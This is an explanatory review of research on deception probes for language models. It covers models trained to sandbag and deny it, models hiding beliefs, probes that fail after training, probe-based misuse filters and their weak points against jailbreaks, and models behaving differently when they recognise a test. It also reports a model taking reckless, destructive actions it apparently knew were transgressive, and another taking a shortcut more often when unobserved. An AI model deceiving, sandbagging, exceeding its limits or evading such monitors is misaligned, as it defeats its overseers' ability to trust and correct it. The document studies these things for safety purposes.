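Deception probes detect lies much better when a prompt tells the model to lie than when the model has learned to lie through training. Cooney tested prompted lies on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, a much wider range than in most research on internals. The models answered trivia questions under system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying, and the test included only questions they could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. Lies were easier to detect in more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

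The second test used 13 models that Cooney had trained to hide something, each based on one of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. For example, some deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English and denied it when asked. The table gives the AUC and the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

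| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Logits for 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If the scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.75 would allow an accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold. Part of the first probe's drop in accuracy to 0.52 therefore probably comes from a misplaced threshold, as in Villuri and colleagues' logic task. But an evaluator would need labelled examples of the new lies to find a better threshold.

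Cooney also gave untrained models one of the secrets, the user's gender, in a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe still had an accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training caused the later drop in its accuracy. The other two detectors were near chance even without the training, so this kind of lie was enough to make them fail.

A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning as well as the reply, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favors this detector because Cooney kept only cases where the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

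Liars' Bench, a benchmark from 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models. In one of its seven data sets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.12 on this set, so it usually gave honest replies a higher lie score than lies.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tried to do better without labelled lies. They had each model play honest and deceptive characters, then subtracted the average hidden state for the honest ones from the average for the deceptive ones. In three of the four models, the resulting direction ranked the benchmark's lies better than probes trained on a single data set did. But when they set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each data set, none of the six detectors they compared caught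 more than 47% of the lies on any model. At that rate, fewer than 5% of the alarms in the example above would be correct.

Cooney distinguishes a weak hope for lie detectors, that they will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a certain goal. Cooney considers the weak hope plausible and the strong hope far out of reach for current methods. A detector could fulfill the weak hope without detecting lying itself, as long as it responds to something that often accompanies misbehavior.

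### Knowing when a model is lying

All of these scores depend on labels, and it is hard to establish that a model is lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may do so by reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. A model may also say something false because it is playing a part. One test prompt casts it as a secret service agent whom the president is questioning about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president, but it also described its own posture and expression between the lines of dialogue, as if it were writing fiction.

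A prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its claim was false but sincere. Prompts that made the pretence more obvious did not have this effect.

Such cases can make a detector's benchmark score too low or too high. If a fifth of the statements labelled as lies are sincere mistakes, a perfect detector will seem to catch only 80% of the lies. If most of them are role-play, a detector that only recognises fiction will score well but miss real lies.

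A model sometimes states in its written reasoning that it intends to deceive, so labelling lies by that reasoning removes much of the doubt about whether a statement is a lie. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models. However, it labels deception as honest when the model doesn't write down its intent. It therefore can't show whether a detector would catch such deception, which is where an internal measure would be most valuable.

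For trained models, Cooney looked for signs of the hidden belief in tasks that don't ask about it. For example, if a model secretly believes the user is a woman, its French translation of the user's account of a trip to the bakery should use feminine endings. One model from earlier research, trained to hold that belief, still assumed the user was a man in 23% of cases. Cooney's versions assumed the intended gender in 60% of cases on one base model and 78% on the other. The method is somewhat circular, as Cooney points out, because showing that a model has a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that some method can already expose.

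### Checks before relying on a probe

Five checks address the main ways in which a probe's score can mislead.

| Check | What the evaluator does | What a failure rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Fits the probe to plain statements and tests it on their negations | Reading the score as the truth of the whole statement |
| Transfer | Tests topics and kinds of falsehood that the training data left out | Using the probe on those topics or kinds of falsehood |
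| Baselines | Compares the probe with the logit margin and with a classifier that sees only the text | Claiming that the hidden states add information |
| Intervention | Changes the encoded property and asks several related questions | Treating the property as a cause of consistent answers |
| Retesting | Repeats the other checks after any further training | Applying the old results to the new version |

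A probe that ignores "not" would make a poor lie detector because it would flag the model for truthfully saying that Paris is not in Japan. It would be just as poor at certifying that a statement is true, because it would give the statement and its negation the same verdict.

To test whether a lie probe transfers, an evaluator should vary the format and the reason for lying as well as the topic. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on one of three subjects (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. But all the lies came from prompts that proposed a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize the template. Even a more varied test covers only the kinds of falsehood it includes, and Ying and colleagues' truth probes mostly missed sycophantic answers.

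A probe's training data can also leave unclear what the probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true number and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted only to those trials could be measuring either. With rivals, they are opposites, so the probe's AUC for the truth and its AUC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

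Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play this game until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a truth probe fitted to the ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 on the rival trials, while a probe fitted to both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may simply have found a copy of the number in the prompt. The result still shows that a score far below chance is no evidence that the truth is missing from the hidden states.

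A rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge, without using hidden states, has an AUC of 0.916 for Llama on the false denials of knowledge in Liars' Bench. It scores this well because 125 of the model's 139 lies are denials. Al Zami and colleagues removed this clue by comparing 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." At the model's middle layer, none of the directions based on role-play did better on these replies than random directions could.

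They then built a direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, such as unrecorded private details about real places. They put the same denial after every question, so the wording of the reply could not affect the result. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two of the four models, narrowly in a third and not in the fourth. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so differences between the questions may have contributed to the separation.

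If the text or the logit margin does as well as the probe, the detector may still be useful, but the evaluator could build it without access to the model's internals.

Intervening on the internal property to see whether the answers change coherently matters much more for certifying consistency than for detecting lies. A probe can expose a lie by reading information that the model doesn't use, but certifying consistency requires a reason to expect consistent answers to untested questions. If the answers don't change coherently, the evaluator has only a correlation, which may not hold in new conditions.

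Ordinary training can unintentionally spoil a probe. Jayabahu cites a result from Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained four models with rewards for verifiably correct results and never used the probe in training. Afterwards, the probe's average AUC on unfamiliar kinds of data was 0.376. Training can also change a model's internals in ways that mislead a monitor, so passing these checks once doesn't make a probe safe to use indefinitely.

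Fitting a new probe to each version of a model is not a complete solution, because the probes may differ more than the versions do. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different system prompts for the game without changing its weights. Truth probes fitted separately to the ally trials for each prompt had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival trials. A single probe fitted under one other prompt and left unchanged had AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on the same trials. For the prompt with the largest gap, the new probe scored 0.080 and the old one 0.986, although both classified the ally trials perfectly. Evaluators should therefore report results for both the old and new probes, and include deceptive examples when fitting the new one.

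### Probes as cheap filters

Companies already use probes for a simpler job, detecting harmful requests. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so running a probe on them costs almost nothing, while having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost of the service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

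They recommend combining a probe with a language model. The system allows requests that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 8% of the requests, the combination had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Another combination did better than Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) similarly found that combining probes with language models worked better than either alone, except when the language model was the largest one tested.

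Checking alarms a second time also helps with rare events. Suppose a reviewer examines the 1,094 alarms in the earlier example and confirms 90% of the real lies and 5% of the false alarms. The confirmed alarms would include about 86 lies and 50 honest statements, raising the share of correct alarms from 9% to 63%. The reviewer would wrongly dismiss about 10 lies.

The case for using probes as filters is strong when incoming requests resemble the training data but weaker when they don't. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. One cause is averaging the probe's score over all the tokens, which dilutes the effect of a few harmful ones. Suppose the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0, and a prompt has 10 harmful tokens that score 5 each while all the others score −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 20 tokens, which raises an alarm,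 but −0.94 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, which doesn't. A probe that uses the highest score gives 5 in both cases, and Kramár and colleagues found that designs based on this idea handled long prompts better. Their methods did not fully solve the problems with conversations of several turns or with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

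Labels are a problem here too. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) takes its labels from a language model, and its evaluation excludes passages that the model did not label. The scores therefore measure agreement with that model, possibly on the easier cases. It is not yet known whether the probes work on other deployed systems or on a model that tries to evade them.

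A misuse probe classifies what the user wants. It doesn't depend on whether the hidden states match the answer, so its success is little evidence that a lie detector or a certificate would work. Combining a probe with a language model may also help less with detecting lies than with detecting misuse. On Liars' Bench, a language model that read the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it couldn't detect false denials of knowledge, because a transcript doesn't reveal what the tested model knows.

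### Models that recognize tests

Developers have begun to use internal measures in safety assessments of closed models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. The company also monitored the training of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. An automated pipeline sampled transcripts and looked for internal features related to deception, cheating and awareness of being tested, according to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of that model's system card (a developer's published account of its tests).

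Demand for internal measures may grow. Most monitors of AI agents are other models that read the agent's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

A model that recognizes a test may have different internals then than in ordinary use. If every lie in a probe's training data comes from an obviously artificial scenario, the probe could learn to detect artificiality, pass every test built the same way, and then miss real lies. This is a practical concern because when Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from a common honesty benchmark and asked who had probably written them, it often said the writer was an AI safety researcher.

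Recognizing a test can also change what a model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, in an experiment the researcher calls very tentative. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same sentence made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). The experiment did not measure internals, but if behavior can change this much, evaluators can't assume that a probe's accuracy or false-alarm rate will stay the same outside the test.

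Internal measures can help detect when a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a method from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of the test seemed to shape what the model did. In 43% of transcripts, the judge connected this awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no information about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% figure is also based on a judge's interpretation of the readouts, which is weaker evidence than an intervention.

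A more direct test is to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behavior changes. Anthropic reports such an experiment in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. As with any ablation, finding no change would be weak evidence that the representation has no effect on behavior, because the model may also encode the same information elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluation more often than the company believes.
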